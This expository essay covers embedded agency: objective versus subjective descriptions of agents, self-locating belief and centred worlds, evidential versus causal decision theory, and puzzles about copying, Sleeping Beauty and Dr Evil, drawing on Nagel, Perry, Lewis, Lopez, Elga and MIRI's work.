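# Subjective and objective descriptions of an agent, and the difficulty of reasoning formally about oneself

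## Two ways to describe the same agent

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on what it observes, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a chess program. An objective description treats the agent as one thing among others in the world, and is true or false regardless of who considers it. A subjective description is given from one agent's point of view, and covers what that agent observes, what it can do and where it is. An agent has difficulty reasoning about a world that contains itself because it needs both descriptions and has to fit them together.

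The problem is an old one in philosophy. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel devoted *The View from Nowhere* (1986) to a single problem, which a review in The New York Review of Books quotes him as stating: "how to combine the perspective of a particular person inside the world" with a view of that world from outside. His earlier work *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979) describes how a thinker gets from one view to the other by stepping back from an existing view of the world and forming a new conception that includes the old view and its relation to the world. Nagel thought that a thinker could repeat this step to reach more and more objective conceptions, but that some parts of reality are better understood from a less detached standpoint.

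### A robot in front of two doors

Suppose a robot running a program, A, stands in front of two doors. Its battery is low, and a charger is behind one of them.

An objective description of this scene starts with the complete state of the building at noon, including the positions of the doors and the charger, the voltages in the robot's circuits, and the memory that holds the text of A. It also includes the dynamics, a rule that turns the state at one moment into the state at the next. Applying the rule enough times gives a state in which the robot is halfway through the left door. The robot's action is a fact about the building, like the colour of the paint. An engineer upstairs and a second robot in the cellar would get the same answer from the same starting state.

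In its own description, the robot has a short record of what it has done and seen. It switched on its camera, and the camera returned an image of two closed doors. It can go left or right, but the record does not include which it will do because the computation that decides this is still running.

These descriptions are consistent with each other. Even a program with only one possible output has to run before anyone, including its owner, can read the output. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that an agent might know the true physics of its world and the initial conditions, and still be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. So "left" can already follow from the state at noon even though the robot does not know it.

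*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) turns this informal claim into a theorem. Its world consists of a state $\omega$, which puts a symbol in each of countably many cells, and a function $\mathbb{T}$ that gives the next state, $\omega' = \mathbb{T}(\omega)$. The world must be able to run any program, and $\mathbb{T}$ must be local, meaning that each cell's next symbol depends only on a finite neighbourhood and the same rule applies to every cell. Conway's Game of Life meets both requirements. It is a grid of black and white cells in which a cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a finite patch of cells with three parts, for inputs, outputs and internal state, and $\mathbb{T}$ updates it along with the rest of the world.

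Lewandowski and colleagues then prove that, under one condition, this patch is equivalent to a decision-maker with a memory, which receives observations from an environment it only partly sees and sends actions back. Over some fixed number of steps, nothing outside the internal state may influence it except the input cells. When this holds, both descriptions are exact accounts of the same cells. The theorem does not apply if, for example, a technician can open the robot's casing and rewrite its memory, because the world can then change the internal state without going through the camera.

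### Actions, percepts, policies and universes

The usual notation for the subjective description comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, both use it. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward. The history before step $t$ is the sequence

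$$h_{<t} = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \ldots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}.$$

A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action after each history, $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability of each percept after each history and action, $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$, and does not specify how the agent picks its actions.

For the robot, $a_1$ is switching on the camera and $e_1$ is the image of two closed doors. The second action is left or right, and the second percept is a charger or an empty room. Suppose program A always goes left in this situation, so $\pi(\text{left} \mid h_{<2}) = 1$. Suppose also that the building's owner puts the charger on the left nine days out of ten, so the environment gives the charger a probability of 0.9 after "left" and 0.1 after "right".

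Meulemans and colleagues combine the two rules into a single one, which they call a universe and write $\lambda$. A universe gives probabilities to whole histories, actions included:

$$\lambda(a_1 e_1 \ldots a_t e_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\, \nu(e_k \mid h_{<k} a_k).$$

In the robot's universe, the history ending in "left, charger" has probability 0.9, the history ending in "left, empty room" has probability 0.1, and every history containing "right" has probability 0. A universe is a step towards the objective description because the rule now generates the agent's actions too, but the histories still list what one particular agent does and perceives.

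To recover the environment's probability of a charger after "left" from the universe, we divide the probability of "left, charger" by the probability of "left", which gives $0.9/1$. For "right", the door that the robot does not take, the same division gives $0/0$, so the environment's probability of 0.1 cannot be recovered. The ratio exists only if the universe gives every action a probability above zero, and an agent that is certain of its own behaviour violates that condition.

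### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to contrast two kinds of agent. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can model the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing instead. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game.

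Demski and Garrabrant use the term "dualistic" for agents like this, which stand outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. Meulemans and colleagues call them "decoupled". The best-known formal example is AIXI, an idealized mathematical model of a learning agent, which Wyeth and Hutter also compare to a person playing a video game.

Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she is trying to affect. Like the robot in the building, she is an embedded agent, and she lacks three things that Alexei has.

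Emmy has no guaranteed input and output channels. Alexei can compare what the game would return for each button, but Emmy is part of her environment and takes only one action in it. Demski and Garrabrant write that which action she takes is "just another fact about the environment", and they find it unclear what it means for her to choose a better action than the rest. Her world may also be large enough to contain copies of her. If a second robot in the cellar runs program A, the output of A occurs in two places, and it is no longer obvious which of the two events counts as the robot's action.

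She also lacks room for a full model of herself. A memory of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible states, and a record that distinguishes them all takes $n$ bits, which would fill the memory and leave no room for information about the doors. One reader of the forum version of *Embedded Agency* objected that many fractals contain exact miniature copies of themselves, so a part can in principle hold a perfect image of the whole. Another replied that this works only for infinite sets, where a part can have as many elements as the whole, and that real computers have finite memory. The reply seems right, though she can still easily store the text of program A, which can be short. She cannot store her complete current state plus the state of everything else. Her hypotheses may therefore fail to include a correct and fully detailed one, whereas the standard theory of learning from evidence assumes that the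 truth is among the hypotheses from the start.

Finally, Emmy is part of her world and made of the same stuff as everything else in it, whereas Alexei can treat himself as an atom that never changes. She can therefore break, others can alter her, and she can try to improve herself without being sure that the changes will be improvements.

Demski and Garrabrant warn that these difficulties are entangled. For instance, copies of Emmy are possible because the world is so much larger than she is, and those copies leave her without clean input and output channels. The theorem of Lewandowski and colleagues suggests that some of the difficulties are also easier to avoid than others. An embedded agent can have clean inputs and outputs if its surroundings are arranged in the right way, but it can never be as large as the world it is in.

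### Three senses of "subjective"

The word "subjective" has at least three uses relevant to agents, but only one matters for the contrast between the robot's two descriptions.

Here, a description is subjective if its truth depends on the speaker's point of view. "The charger is behind the door on my left" is subjective because its truth depends on who is speaking and where they stand. "The charger is behind the east door" is objective, though it can still be wrong. If the charger is behind the west door, that sentence is false no matter who says it.

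A second use concerns conscious experience, such as what it is like to see red or to be in pain. People easily confuse this with point of view, partly because Nagel himself tied them together. In his 1974 article on bats, quoted in The Ethics Centre's *Big Thinker Thomas Nagel*, he wrote that "every subjective phenomenon is essentially connected with a single point of view". But a point of view does not require conscious experience. In his 1979 lectures, Nagel treated the question of whether physics must mention points of view as separate from the problem of consciousness, which would remain whatever the answer. Adele Lopez's essay *0th Person and 1st Person Logic* (2024) gives the example of a simple hand-coded robot with a sensor for red light. "My sensor sees red" is a statement from the robot's point of view whether or not the robot feels anything, and Lopez says explicitly that the robot's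 "experience" is only a combination of sensor values.

The third use comes from probability theory. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proposed that a probability is a person's degree of belief. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* sets out one standard argument that such degrees must obey the laws of probability, which is that a bookmaker could otherwise sell the believer a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Personal probabilities can attach to either kind of description. The robot may be 90 per cent sure that the charger is behind the east door, and 50 per cent sure that it is the robot upstairs and not the one in the cellar. Only the second belief is about the robot's own place in the world.

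### Evidential and causal decision theory

An agent comparing its options has to ask what is likely to happen if it takes each one, and there are two main accounts of what "if" means here. In evidential decision theory, the agent judges an act by what taking it would indicate about the world, and in causal decision theory, by what taking it would bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes auspicious acts, which are signs of a good outcome, from efficacious acts, which help to produce one, although the same act is usually both.

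They differ in the prisoner's dilemma when the two players are alike. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives numbers for this case that also apply to the doors. Suppose a second robot with a similar program faces its own pair of doors in another building, and the two robots do not communicate. The hours of battery life each robot loses depend on what both of them do. The entries are the first robot's losses.

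| | Other robot goes left | Other robot goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot goes left** | −5 | 0 |
| **Robot goes right** | −8 | −1 |

The robot is 80 per cent confident that the other will do whatever it does itself. On the evidential account it uses the probabilities of the other's move given its own:

$$\text{left: } 0.8(-5) + 0.2(0) = -4, \qquad \text{right: } 0.2(-8) + 0.8(-1) = -2.4.$$

Right is better. On the causal account, however, the robot's choice doesn't affect the other's, so the probability $p$ that the other goes left is the same for both options. Left then has the value $-5p$ and right has the value $-1 - 7p$, so left is better by $1 + 2p$, whatever $p$ is.

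Defenders of the causal answer point out that a friend who could see the other robot would advise "left" in either case, and that it is odd for the robot to reject advice it knows in advance. They add that a choice should aim at good results, whereas going right only gets the robot good news. In favor of the evidential answer, robots that go right in this situation lose less on average than robots that go left, and the theory needs no account of causation, a notion some philosophers distrust. Schwarz reports that philosophers have argued over such cases for more than fifty years with no consensus in sight.

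The dispute is closely related to the two descriptions. Suppose both robots run program A on identical inputs. Seen from outside, they must produce the same output, so two of the four cells in the table are impossible, and the only possible results are −5 for both and −1 for both. From the first robot's standpoint, the other robot is a distant object that it cannot affect. Demski and Garrabrant observe that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". Meulemans and colleagues distinguish evidential from causal agents by how they learn. An evidential agent treats its own action as evidence about which universe it is in, while a causal agent, when it plans, revises its beliefs about the universe only in response to percepts.

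### Four questions

An agent in Emmy's position, with a good objective description of her world in hand, still faces questions that Alexei can ignore.

An agent can have a complete objective description of the world without knowing which thing in it is itself. For example, a complete plan of a building with three robots in it does not show which robot is reading the plan. MIRI suggests that an agent may need a separate "bridging hypothesis" to connect what it knows about itself by introspection with its model of the universe.

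To answer the question "What will I do?", the robot could try to work out the output of program A the way the engineer upstairs does. But the robot's attempt is part of what program A is doing, and may change the result.

To choose the left door for a reason, the robot needs some view of what would happen if it chose the right one. If it can already derive that it will go left, the probability of any outcome given that it goes right is undefined ($0/0$), and logic allows any conclusion to follow from the false assumption that it goes right.

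When a robot's plan runs over several days, it depends on what the robot will conclude tomorrow, perhaps after rewriting parts of its own program. The robot therefore needs to know whether it can trust its own reasoning, but it can check tomorrow's reasoning only with the reasoning it has today. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 strictly limits how far a consistent reasoner can prove that its own reasoning is reliable.

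## Three identical robots: knowing the world without knowing which one is me

In 1979 the American philosophers John Perry and David Lewis published the standard examples of someone who knows the relevant facts about the world but not which person he is.

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a tall supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with each lap. Finally he realized that "I was the shopper I was trying to catch", and he rearranged the sack in his own cart.

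His behaviour changed, so presumably his beliefs did too. But he had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He could also have forgotten his own name, believed that John Perry was making a mess, and gone looking for John Perry. Everyone else in the shop could have believed the same thing without touching their carts. His behaviour changed because he came to believe "I am making a mess", and Perry argued that no replacement for "I" would explain what he did. Indexicals are words like "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when.

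*Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis, 1979) describes two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Since they already know all the facts about their world, they must lack some other kind of knowledge.

The example is so strange that one might doubt such gods are possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) explains that it has to be strange because, if a god had any description that he knew fitted only himself, he could work out which god he was from an ordinary fact about the world. Perry gives a less unusual case in which two people share the relevant beliefs but act differently. A bear attacks John while David looks on. Both believe that a bear is attacking John, but John curls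 up into a ball and David runs for help.

### Centred worlds

These examples are a problem for the simple theory that the content of a belief is a set of possible worlds, or complete ways the world might be. Lewis instead took the content of a belief to be a set of centred worlds. A centred world is a triple $(w, i, t)$, where $w$ is a possible world and $i$ and $t$ are an individual and a time in that world. When time doesn't matter, the pair $(w, i)$ is enough.

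The gods have ruled out every possible world except $w$, but two centred worlds remain, $(w, m)$ for the manna thrower and $(w, c)$ for the god on the coldest mountain. "Manna falls from the tallest mountain" is true at both, while "I throw manna" is true only at $(w, m)$. A belief about what the world is like corresponds to a set that contains either all the inhabitants of a given world or none of them, whereas the set for a self-locating belief can include some inhabitants of a world and exclude others.

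Perry kept the old contents and distinguished what someone believes from the state through which they believe it. Suppose Gennaro looks into a mirror, which he takes to be a window, and sees a man whose trousers are on fire. He believes of that man, who is Gennaro, that his trousers are on fire. When he realizes his mistake, he believes the same thing through a different state, which he would express as "my trousers are on fire", and he acts. If Hector were in that second state, he would believe that Hector's trousers were on fire. A state of this kind is a function from contexts to sets of worlds. If a context is just an individual and a time, the function carries the same information as a set of centred worlds, so the two repairs are formally close.

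Lewis thought that decision theory would need very little change to accommodate centred worlds. But conditionalization, the usual rule for learning from evidence, never lowers a probability of 1, and a professor who is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon has to give up that certainty at noon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general consensus, prompted largely by the Sleeping Beauty problem, that the rule needs some amendment.

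### Worlds and experiences

In *0th Person and 1st Person Logic*, Lopez extends the example of one robot with a red-light sensor to a world with three such robots. We can list every possible world if we assume that they differ only in which sensors detect red. R stands for a sensor that detects red and N for one that does not, in the order robot 1, robot 2, robot 3. This gives $2^3 = 8$ worlds: RRR, RRN, RNR, NRR, RNN, NRN, NNR and NNN.

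The ordinary way to give "my sensor sees red" a meaning is to pick out the worlds in which it is true. The obvious candidates are these.

| Possible reading | Worlds in which it is true |
|---|---|
| Robot 1's sensor sees red | RRR, RRN, RNR, RNN |
| Robot 2's sensor sees red | RRR, RRN, NRR, NRN |
| Robot 3's sensor sees red | RRR, RNR, NRR, NNR |
| Some robot's sensor sees red | All except NNN |
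| Every robot's sensor sees red | RRR |

None of these works for all three robots, and neither does any other set of worlds. In RNN, robot 1 should accept "my sensor sees red" and robot 2 should reject it. But a set of worlds either contains RNN or doesn't, so both robots get the same answer. The same problem arises in all six worlds where the sensors disagree.

A robot that knew its own number could use the corresponding row of the table, but knowing the exact world is not enough to work out that number. A robot that knows the world is RNN but has not yet read its sensor could be any of the three. If it then reads R, it must be robot 1. If it reads N, it could be robot 2 or robot 3, even though it already knows every fact about the world.

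Lopez concludes that "my sensor sees red" picks out a set of experiences. An experience is a combination of sensor values, so here there are only two, R and N, and the meaning of the sentence is the set $\{R\}$. Her two logics differ in what they take sentences to be about:

- In 0th-person logic, a sentence stands for a set of worlds. It is True if the actual world is in the set and False otherwise, and all reasoners in the same world should agree.
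- In 1st-person logic, a sentence stands for a set of experiences. It is Here if the reasoner's current experience is in the set and Absent otherwise. The judgement applies only to the robot that is reasoning, and the same robot may judge differently later.

The rules for "and", "or" and "not" are the same in both, since they are operations on sets. If each robot also has a blue sensor, there are four possible experiences. "My sensors see red" then stands for a set of two experiences, red alone and red with blue, and "my sensors see red and not blue" stands for the set containing only the first.

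Lopez thinks a robot needs both logics. It uses the first-person one to reason about its own signals, and the other to communicate with other robots or keep a record for its future self. It can also translate between them. In the example, a reading of R rules out the world NNN, and knowing that the world is RRR rules out a reading of N. But the translation loses information. Lopez says it is not an isomorphism (an exact match between the two structures), and the precise relation between them remains to be worked out.

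Experiences are also coarser than centred worlds. The example has $8 \times 3 = 24$ centred worlds, and "my sensor sees red" holds at 12 of them. "I am robot 2" holds at 8 but corresponds to no set of experiences, because a sensor reading does not include the robot's number. The robot may want to know which robot it is, but first-person logic therefore has no sentence for this unless one of the robot's sensors can detect its number.

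A commenter on the essay raised a related problem with "I will see red". The sentence is partly about the present reasoner and partly about a future agent, whose existence is a fact about the world. Lopez suggested that a robot could store its experiences in memory and find its future selves by searching its world model for agents that remember its present experience. She acknowledged that the semantics are "a bit confusing", and copying the robot makes them harder.

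### A variable for "which agent I am"

Another commenter doubted that first-person logic was needed, because the robot could use a variable $X$ for "which agent I am" and write $\text{sees}(X, \text{red})$. Here and Absent would then be ordinary truth and falsity for statements that depend on $X$.

Lopez replied that the robot may not know which agent it is, and that the formula is neither true nor false while $X$ is free. Binding $X$ with a quantifier would give "some robot's sensor sees red" or "every robot's sensor sees red". All three robots agree about those, so neither helps a robot tell itself apart from the others. She added that the variable almost works, but that one has to interpret "True" and "False" a bit differently.

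Replying this way means conceding most of the objection. Logicians routinely evaluate a formula with a free variable relative to a value for that variable. The formula is true at the centred world (RNN, 1), where $X$ refers to robot 1, and false at (RNN, 2). So a variable can stand for "I" if we evaluate formulas at centred worlds, and it can also express "I am robot 2". Lopez is still right that the robot doesn't learn the variable's value just because we introduce the variable.

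A robot can sometimes find out which one it is by pointing at itself. One commenter argued that "my sensor" works like "this rock", which picks out one rock among many similar ones because the speaker points at it. Lopez answered that pointing at yourself refers to the very thing you are trying to locate. Pointing does work if a robot raises an arm and sees on a camera feed that only one of the three has done so. But if all three run the same program on the same inputs, they all raise an arm, and the robot still can't tell which one it is.

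### What a robot has to know in order to act

AI researchers had already built a logic along these lines. Lespérance and Levesque (1990), in *Indexical Knowledge in Robot Plans*, took their inspiration from Perry and especially Lewis. They evaluate formulas at an index $(w, a, t)$, made up of a world, an agent and a time, which is a centred world under another name. The term *self* refers to $a$, *now* refers to $t$, and *here* refers to the position of *self*. Knowledge is defined by what the agent cannot rule out:

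$$\text{Know}(\varphi) \text{ holds at } (w,a,t) \text{ if } \varphi \text{ holds at every } (w',a',t')$$

such that, for all agent $a$ knows at time $t$ in $w$, the world is $w'$, it is itself $a'$, and the time is $t'$.

Their robot moves around a grid and can go forward, turn, sense what is on its square, and pick things up or put them down. Suppose it is standing empty-handed on square (3, 4) and knows that there is a cup on square (3, 4). Lespérance and Levesque prove that it may still be unable to get a cup by picking up, because for all it knows it is on square (7, 1), and so it doesn't know that the action would work. If it knows that there is a cup *here*, it can succeed without knowing which square it is on. Knowing that there is a cup where ROB is (their name for the robot) is not enough, because the robot might not know that it is ROB.

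The robot can convert absolute positions into relative ones, but only if it can locate itself:

$$\text{RPOS}(x) = (\text{POS}(x) - \textit{here}) \times \text{ROT}(-\text{ORI}).$$

This takes the absolute position of object $x$, subtracts the robot's own position, and rotates the result to allow for the direction the robot is facing. A map gives $\text{POS}(x)$ but not the robot's position, *here*, or its orientation, ORI.

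A robot can use perception to learn where it is or which robot it is. Suppose it knows from its map that the only pyramid is on square (3, 4), and it is in fact standing there empty-handed. By sensing the shape of the object on its square, it can find out that *here* is (3, 4). Similarly, a robot that knows the world is RNN can find out which robot it is by reading R.

Earlier theories of robot action, such as Robert Moore's, required an agent to know objectively who it was. In *Indexical Knowledge and Robot Action*, Lespérance and Levesque (1995) argue that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for being able to act. They conclude that the knowledge required for action is usually indexical rather than objective.

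Whether the robot needs a symbol for itself is less clear. Beckermann (2003), in *Self-Consciousness in Cognitive Systems*, describes SHRDLU, an early AI program that moved blocks in a simulated scene. It recorded the position of everything in world coordinates, including its own hand, which might be at (2, 5, 7). A robot could instead record an apple as 0.5 metres away at an angle of 8 degrees. This gives the apple's position relative to the robot, but the record doesn't need a symbol for the robot because all distances and angles are measured from it.

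Ismail argues in *Now* that a word for "I" in a robot's internal language would not be an indexical. The language is private, so the thinker is always the same, and "I" is just a constant with a special connection to action. "Now" does change its reference, so a robot has to keep updating its beliefs about the present. Ismail would handle this in the part of the robot that deals with perception and movement, and leave indexicals out of the language the robot reasons in. This seems right for a single robot. But if a designer puts the same program in three robots, the same constant refers to a different robot in each, and anyone describing all three has to keep track of which one is using it.

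### Is the first person essential?

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think philosophers have greatly overrated indexicals. Their *Action Without the First Person Perspective* (2017) compares two explanations of why François ducks under a table. In the personal explanation, François believes that François is about to be shot and that "I am François", concludes that "I am about to be shot", and ducks because he doesn't want that to happen. In the impersonal explanation, he believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will not be shot if François ducks, so François ducks. Cappelen and Dever hold that the impersonal explanation can be complete.

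The main argument against them is that François could have all these impersonal beliefs and desires and still not duck. If he believed he was someone else, he might shout a warning to François instead. José Luis Bermúdez uses this point in a three-step argument for the essential indexical, which Cappelen and Dever discuss in *Understanding 'I'*, a review of his book. The example shows that believing "I am not François" can prevent François from ducking, but it doesn't follow that he needs to believe "I am François" to duck when he has no such mistaken belief.

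Cappelen and Dever also describe how an agent might act without first-person beliefs. In their "action inventory" model, an agent forms third-person intentions and tries to match them with the actions it can perform. It acts if there is a match, and otherwise the intention has no effect. For example, Mike and Andy may both want Mike to drop to the ground because his trousers are on fire, but only Mike can directly make that happen. Cappelen and Dever don't claim that people work this way. They need only one possible counterexample, because they are arguing against the claim that every possible agent needs first-person attitudes.

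The model is harder to apply to three identical robots. Suppose each intends that robot 2 move forward. For only robot 2 to move, its inventory must list "robot 2 moves forward", and the other two inventories must list something else. But then the robots are not identical, because each contains a different label. That label connects a name to a particular set of motors, which is a large part of what "I" was supposed to do.

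Cappelen and Dever's other main objection is that Perry's examples are nothing new. Someone can believe that Clark Kent is making a mess without believing that Superman is, and nobody concludes that beliefs about Superman are a special kind of belief. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Inessential Indexical*, the charge is that Perry shows only that replacing an indexical with another term in an explanation of action may make the explanation false. Perry (2020), in *Revisiting the Essential Indexical*, replies that many critics confuse this issue about substitution with cognitive significance, roughly the difference a way of thinking makes to the thinker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if one theory covers both kinds of case, thinking of someone as oneself may still be a distinctive way of thinking of them. That seems fair, since learning that Clark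 Kent is Superman doesn't by itself lead anyone to rearrange their own cart.

Perry later put less weight on the word "I". Molyneux and Teller, in *Modeling De Se Belief*, quote his later view that what is needed is "the function that the first person performs". When Tarzan says "Tarzan hungry!", his name does the job of "I". The philosopher Ruth Millikan had made a similar point in 1990, imagining creatures that each have a private name they use only to think about themselves as themselves.

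Molyneux and Teller give a simple model of this function. It is meant to explain what it is to ascribe a property to oneself in the relevant way, which they say Lewis never does. An agent keeps a file on each person it knows about, along with a special file labelled "Designated Agent". When it comes to believe that two files are about the same person, it links them. Its reasoning ends in instructions of the form "Instruct agent A to do B". If the file on A is linked to the Designated Agent file, the agent sends the instruction internally and carries it out. Otherwise, it broadcasts the instruction to others.

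This fits the supermarket case. Perry concludes that the messy shopper should fix the sack. At first, his file on the messy shopper is not linked to his Designated Agent file, so he looks for the shopper to tell him. Once the files are linked, he fixes the sack himself. On this account, a belief counts as being about oneself because of how it is connected to action, and explaining that connection requires no prior idea of a self. The model is deliberately crude, and Molyneux and Teller don't claim that it describes how people think.

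Cappelen and Dever could accept much of this, since they deny only that such a mechanism is necessary for every possible agent. In *So You Think You Exist*, Ismael and Pollock instead make the design claim that a robot capable of the same range of cognitive tasks as a human would need special terms for "I", "here" and "now".

Even a robot with a Designated Agent file may not know which robot it is. Suppose robot 2 has just read N and knows that the world is RNN. It can rule out being robot 1, but it can't tell whether to link its Designated Agent file to the file on robot 2 or the one on robot 3. This affects what it does, because if it concludes that it should go forward itself, it goes forward, but if it concludes that robot 2 should go forward, it broadcasts an instruction to robot 2 and stays where it is.

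## An agent about to be copied

A robot that shares its world with two identical robots can ask which of the three it is, but a robot about to enter a copying machine already knows which one it is. It may even have a complete and correct description of what the machine will do. According to this description, several robots will come out, all with the original's memories, and each will see something different, but the description doesn't specify which of these things "I" will see.

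### The copying puzzle

In the comments on *0th Person and 1st Person Logic*, Wei Dai posed a puzzle of this kind to Lopez. At time 1, an experimenter copies the robot and shows the letter O to the original and C to the copy. At time 2, the experimenter copies the copy. The original then sees OO, the first copy sees CO, and the copy of the copy sees CC. Dai asked what probability the robot should give at time 0 to "I will see X", where X is O, C, OO, CO, or CC.

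Lopez applied her idea that a robot's future selves are the agents that remember its present experience. Two robots at time 1 remember time 0, and one of them sees O. If they get equal weight, O and C each have probability 1/2. The same step from time 1 splits the probability of C between the two robots that remember seeing C:

$$P(\text{OO}) = \tfrac12, \qquad P(\text{CO}) = \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac14, \qquad P(\text{CC}) = \tfrac14.$$

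She added that her logic doesn't require the equal weights. Wei Dai replied with three variants that all end with the same three robots seeing the same three displays.

| Procedure | OO | CO | CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzle | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The experimenter makes both copies at time 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Nobody sees a letter at time 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The experimenter makes 999 copies at time 1, shows them all C, and deletes all but one before time 2 | 0.001 | 0.4995 | 0.4995 |

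If nobody sees a letter at time 1, the original and the copy have the same experience at that time, so all three final robots count as successors of either. In the last variant, 999 of the 1,000 robots at time 1 see C, so the probability of seeing C is 0.999. Deleting 998 of them doesn't lower this probability. All 999 had the same experience, so the two robots that later remember seeing C count as successors of each of the 999.

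To see why these shifts look wrong, suppose OO comes with an unpleasant experience that the robot would pay 100 dollars to avoid. The robot's expected loss is 50 dollars in the original puzzle, about 33 dollars in the next two rows and 10 cents in the last. It should therefore pay up to about 17 dollars to avoid seeing a letter at time 1, and almost 50 dollars to have the experimenter make hundreds of extra copies and then delete them. But in every case, one robot has the unpleasant experience at time 2 and two avoid it. Wei Dai called such payments "at best pointless" from the objective point of view.

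The robot could instead count only the final robots and always answer 1/3. This removes the shifts, but it gives C a probability of 2/3 at time 1, when there are only two robots and one of them sees C. If the experimenter decides only after time 1 whether to copy the copy, the robot's expectation about time 1 depends on a decision that nobody has made yet. Wei Dai said every other approach had problems too.

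Another commenter thought the answer depends on how the machine works. If it splits one robot into two, the answers are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If it builds a clone, the robot should be certain of seeing OO, since nothing moves the robot into the clone's body. However, the clone will remember having been certain that it would see OO, and it will be wrong.

### Sleeping Beauty

*On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (Jones and Müller, 2026) summarizes a puzzle about memory loss in which the same competing sets of numbers appear. Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. All the awakenings feel the same to her. The puzzle is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the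 coin landed heads.

In 2000, the philosopher Adam Elga argued that the answer is 1/3. There are three possible awakenings (heads and Monday, tails and Monday, tails and Tuesday), and in his view she should give them equal probability. Betting supports this answer. Suppose she bets a dollar on heads at even odds every time she wakes. Over a thousand repetitions of the experiment, she wins about 500 bets and loses about 1,000.

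David Lewis defended 1/2. On Sunday she knew that the coin was fair and that she would wake up, so waking gives her no new information about the world and no reason to change her mind. If she divides the other half equally between the two tails awakenings, she gets 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, as in Lopez's answer to the copying puzzle. If she then learns that it is Monday, conditionalizing raises her confidence in heads to $\tfrac12 / (\tfrac12 + \tfrac14) = \tfrac23$. This is awkward because she wakes on Monday either way, so the researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin, and she would then be 2/3 confident that a fair coin will land heads.

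Lopez suggests that 1/2 and 1/3 are answers to slightly different questions. In her terms, 1/2 is the probability over worlds that "the coin in fact landed heads", and 1/3 is the probability over experiences that "my sensors will see the heads side of the coin". Berry Groisman made a similar proposal in 2008, which Jones and Müller illustrate with his example of a box of balls. Someone tosses a coin many times, adding one green ball to the box for each heads and two red balls for each tails. The chance of adding a green ball on a given toss is 1/2, but the chance of drawing a green ball from the box approaches 1/3.

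One of Lopez's commenters rejected 1/3 altogether, arguing that the two tails awakenings always occur together, so treating them as mutually exclusive outcomes violates probability theory. This is correct if an outcome is a way the whole week might go, but if outcomes are centred worlds, the two awakenings exclude each other because it is never Monday and Tuesday at once. So the objection shows that 1/3 needs centred worlds, which a defender of 1/3 can accept.

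### Dr Evil and the principle of indifference

Elga later proposed a general rule for such cases, using a story. Dr Evil is in a battlestation on the Moon, threatening to destroy the Earth. He receives a credible message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which has made a duplicate of him, Dup, whose experiences match his exactly, including reading this message. The Force will treat Dup well if he acts in a way that corresponds to surrendering, and will torture him otherwise. Elga thinks that whoever reads the message should be 50 per cent confident of being Dup, and should surrender.

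His principle of indifference is that "similar centred worlds deserve equal credence". Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the individuals at their centres can't tell their situations apart. This doesn't settle the Sleeping Beauty problem by itself. It requires equal credence in the two tails awakenings, which are in the same world, but doesn't determine how likely either is compared with the heads awakening. Someone who assigns 1/2 to the heads awakening and 1/4 to each tails awakening also obeys it.

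Elga's argument for the principle uses a coin that has nothing to do with the duplication. Let $h$ be the chance of heads, and $e$ the reader's credence that he is Dr Evil. Suppose he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Dr Evil, or it landed tails and he is Dup. His credence in heads becomes

$$\frac{h\,e}{h\,e + (1-h)(1-e)}.$$

Elga claims that the reader has learned nothing relevant to the coin, so this should still equal $h$. For any $h$ strictly between 0 and 1, it equals $h$ only if $e = 1/2$.

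Jones and Müller point out that new information can make unrelated events relevant to each other, so it is not enough for Elga's argument that the coin and the duplication are unrelated. Suppose a man with a lottery ticket learns that either the coin landed heads and he won, or it landed tails and he lost. He should be almost certain of tails. Elga's claim that the reader learns nothing about the coin therefore seems to assume that being Dr Evil and being Dup are already on an equal footing, which is close to what he wants to prove. Jones and Müller remain neutral on whether the argument succeeds.

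### Freya in two rooms

Jones and Müller use copying to argue for a general limit on physical theories. In their first thought experiment, an agent called Freya goes to sleep in a closed laboratory and a machine duplicates her. One copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room. After both have seen their rooms, the experimenters put them back to sleep, erase their memories of the colours and merge them into a single Freya, who wakes in an exit room.

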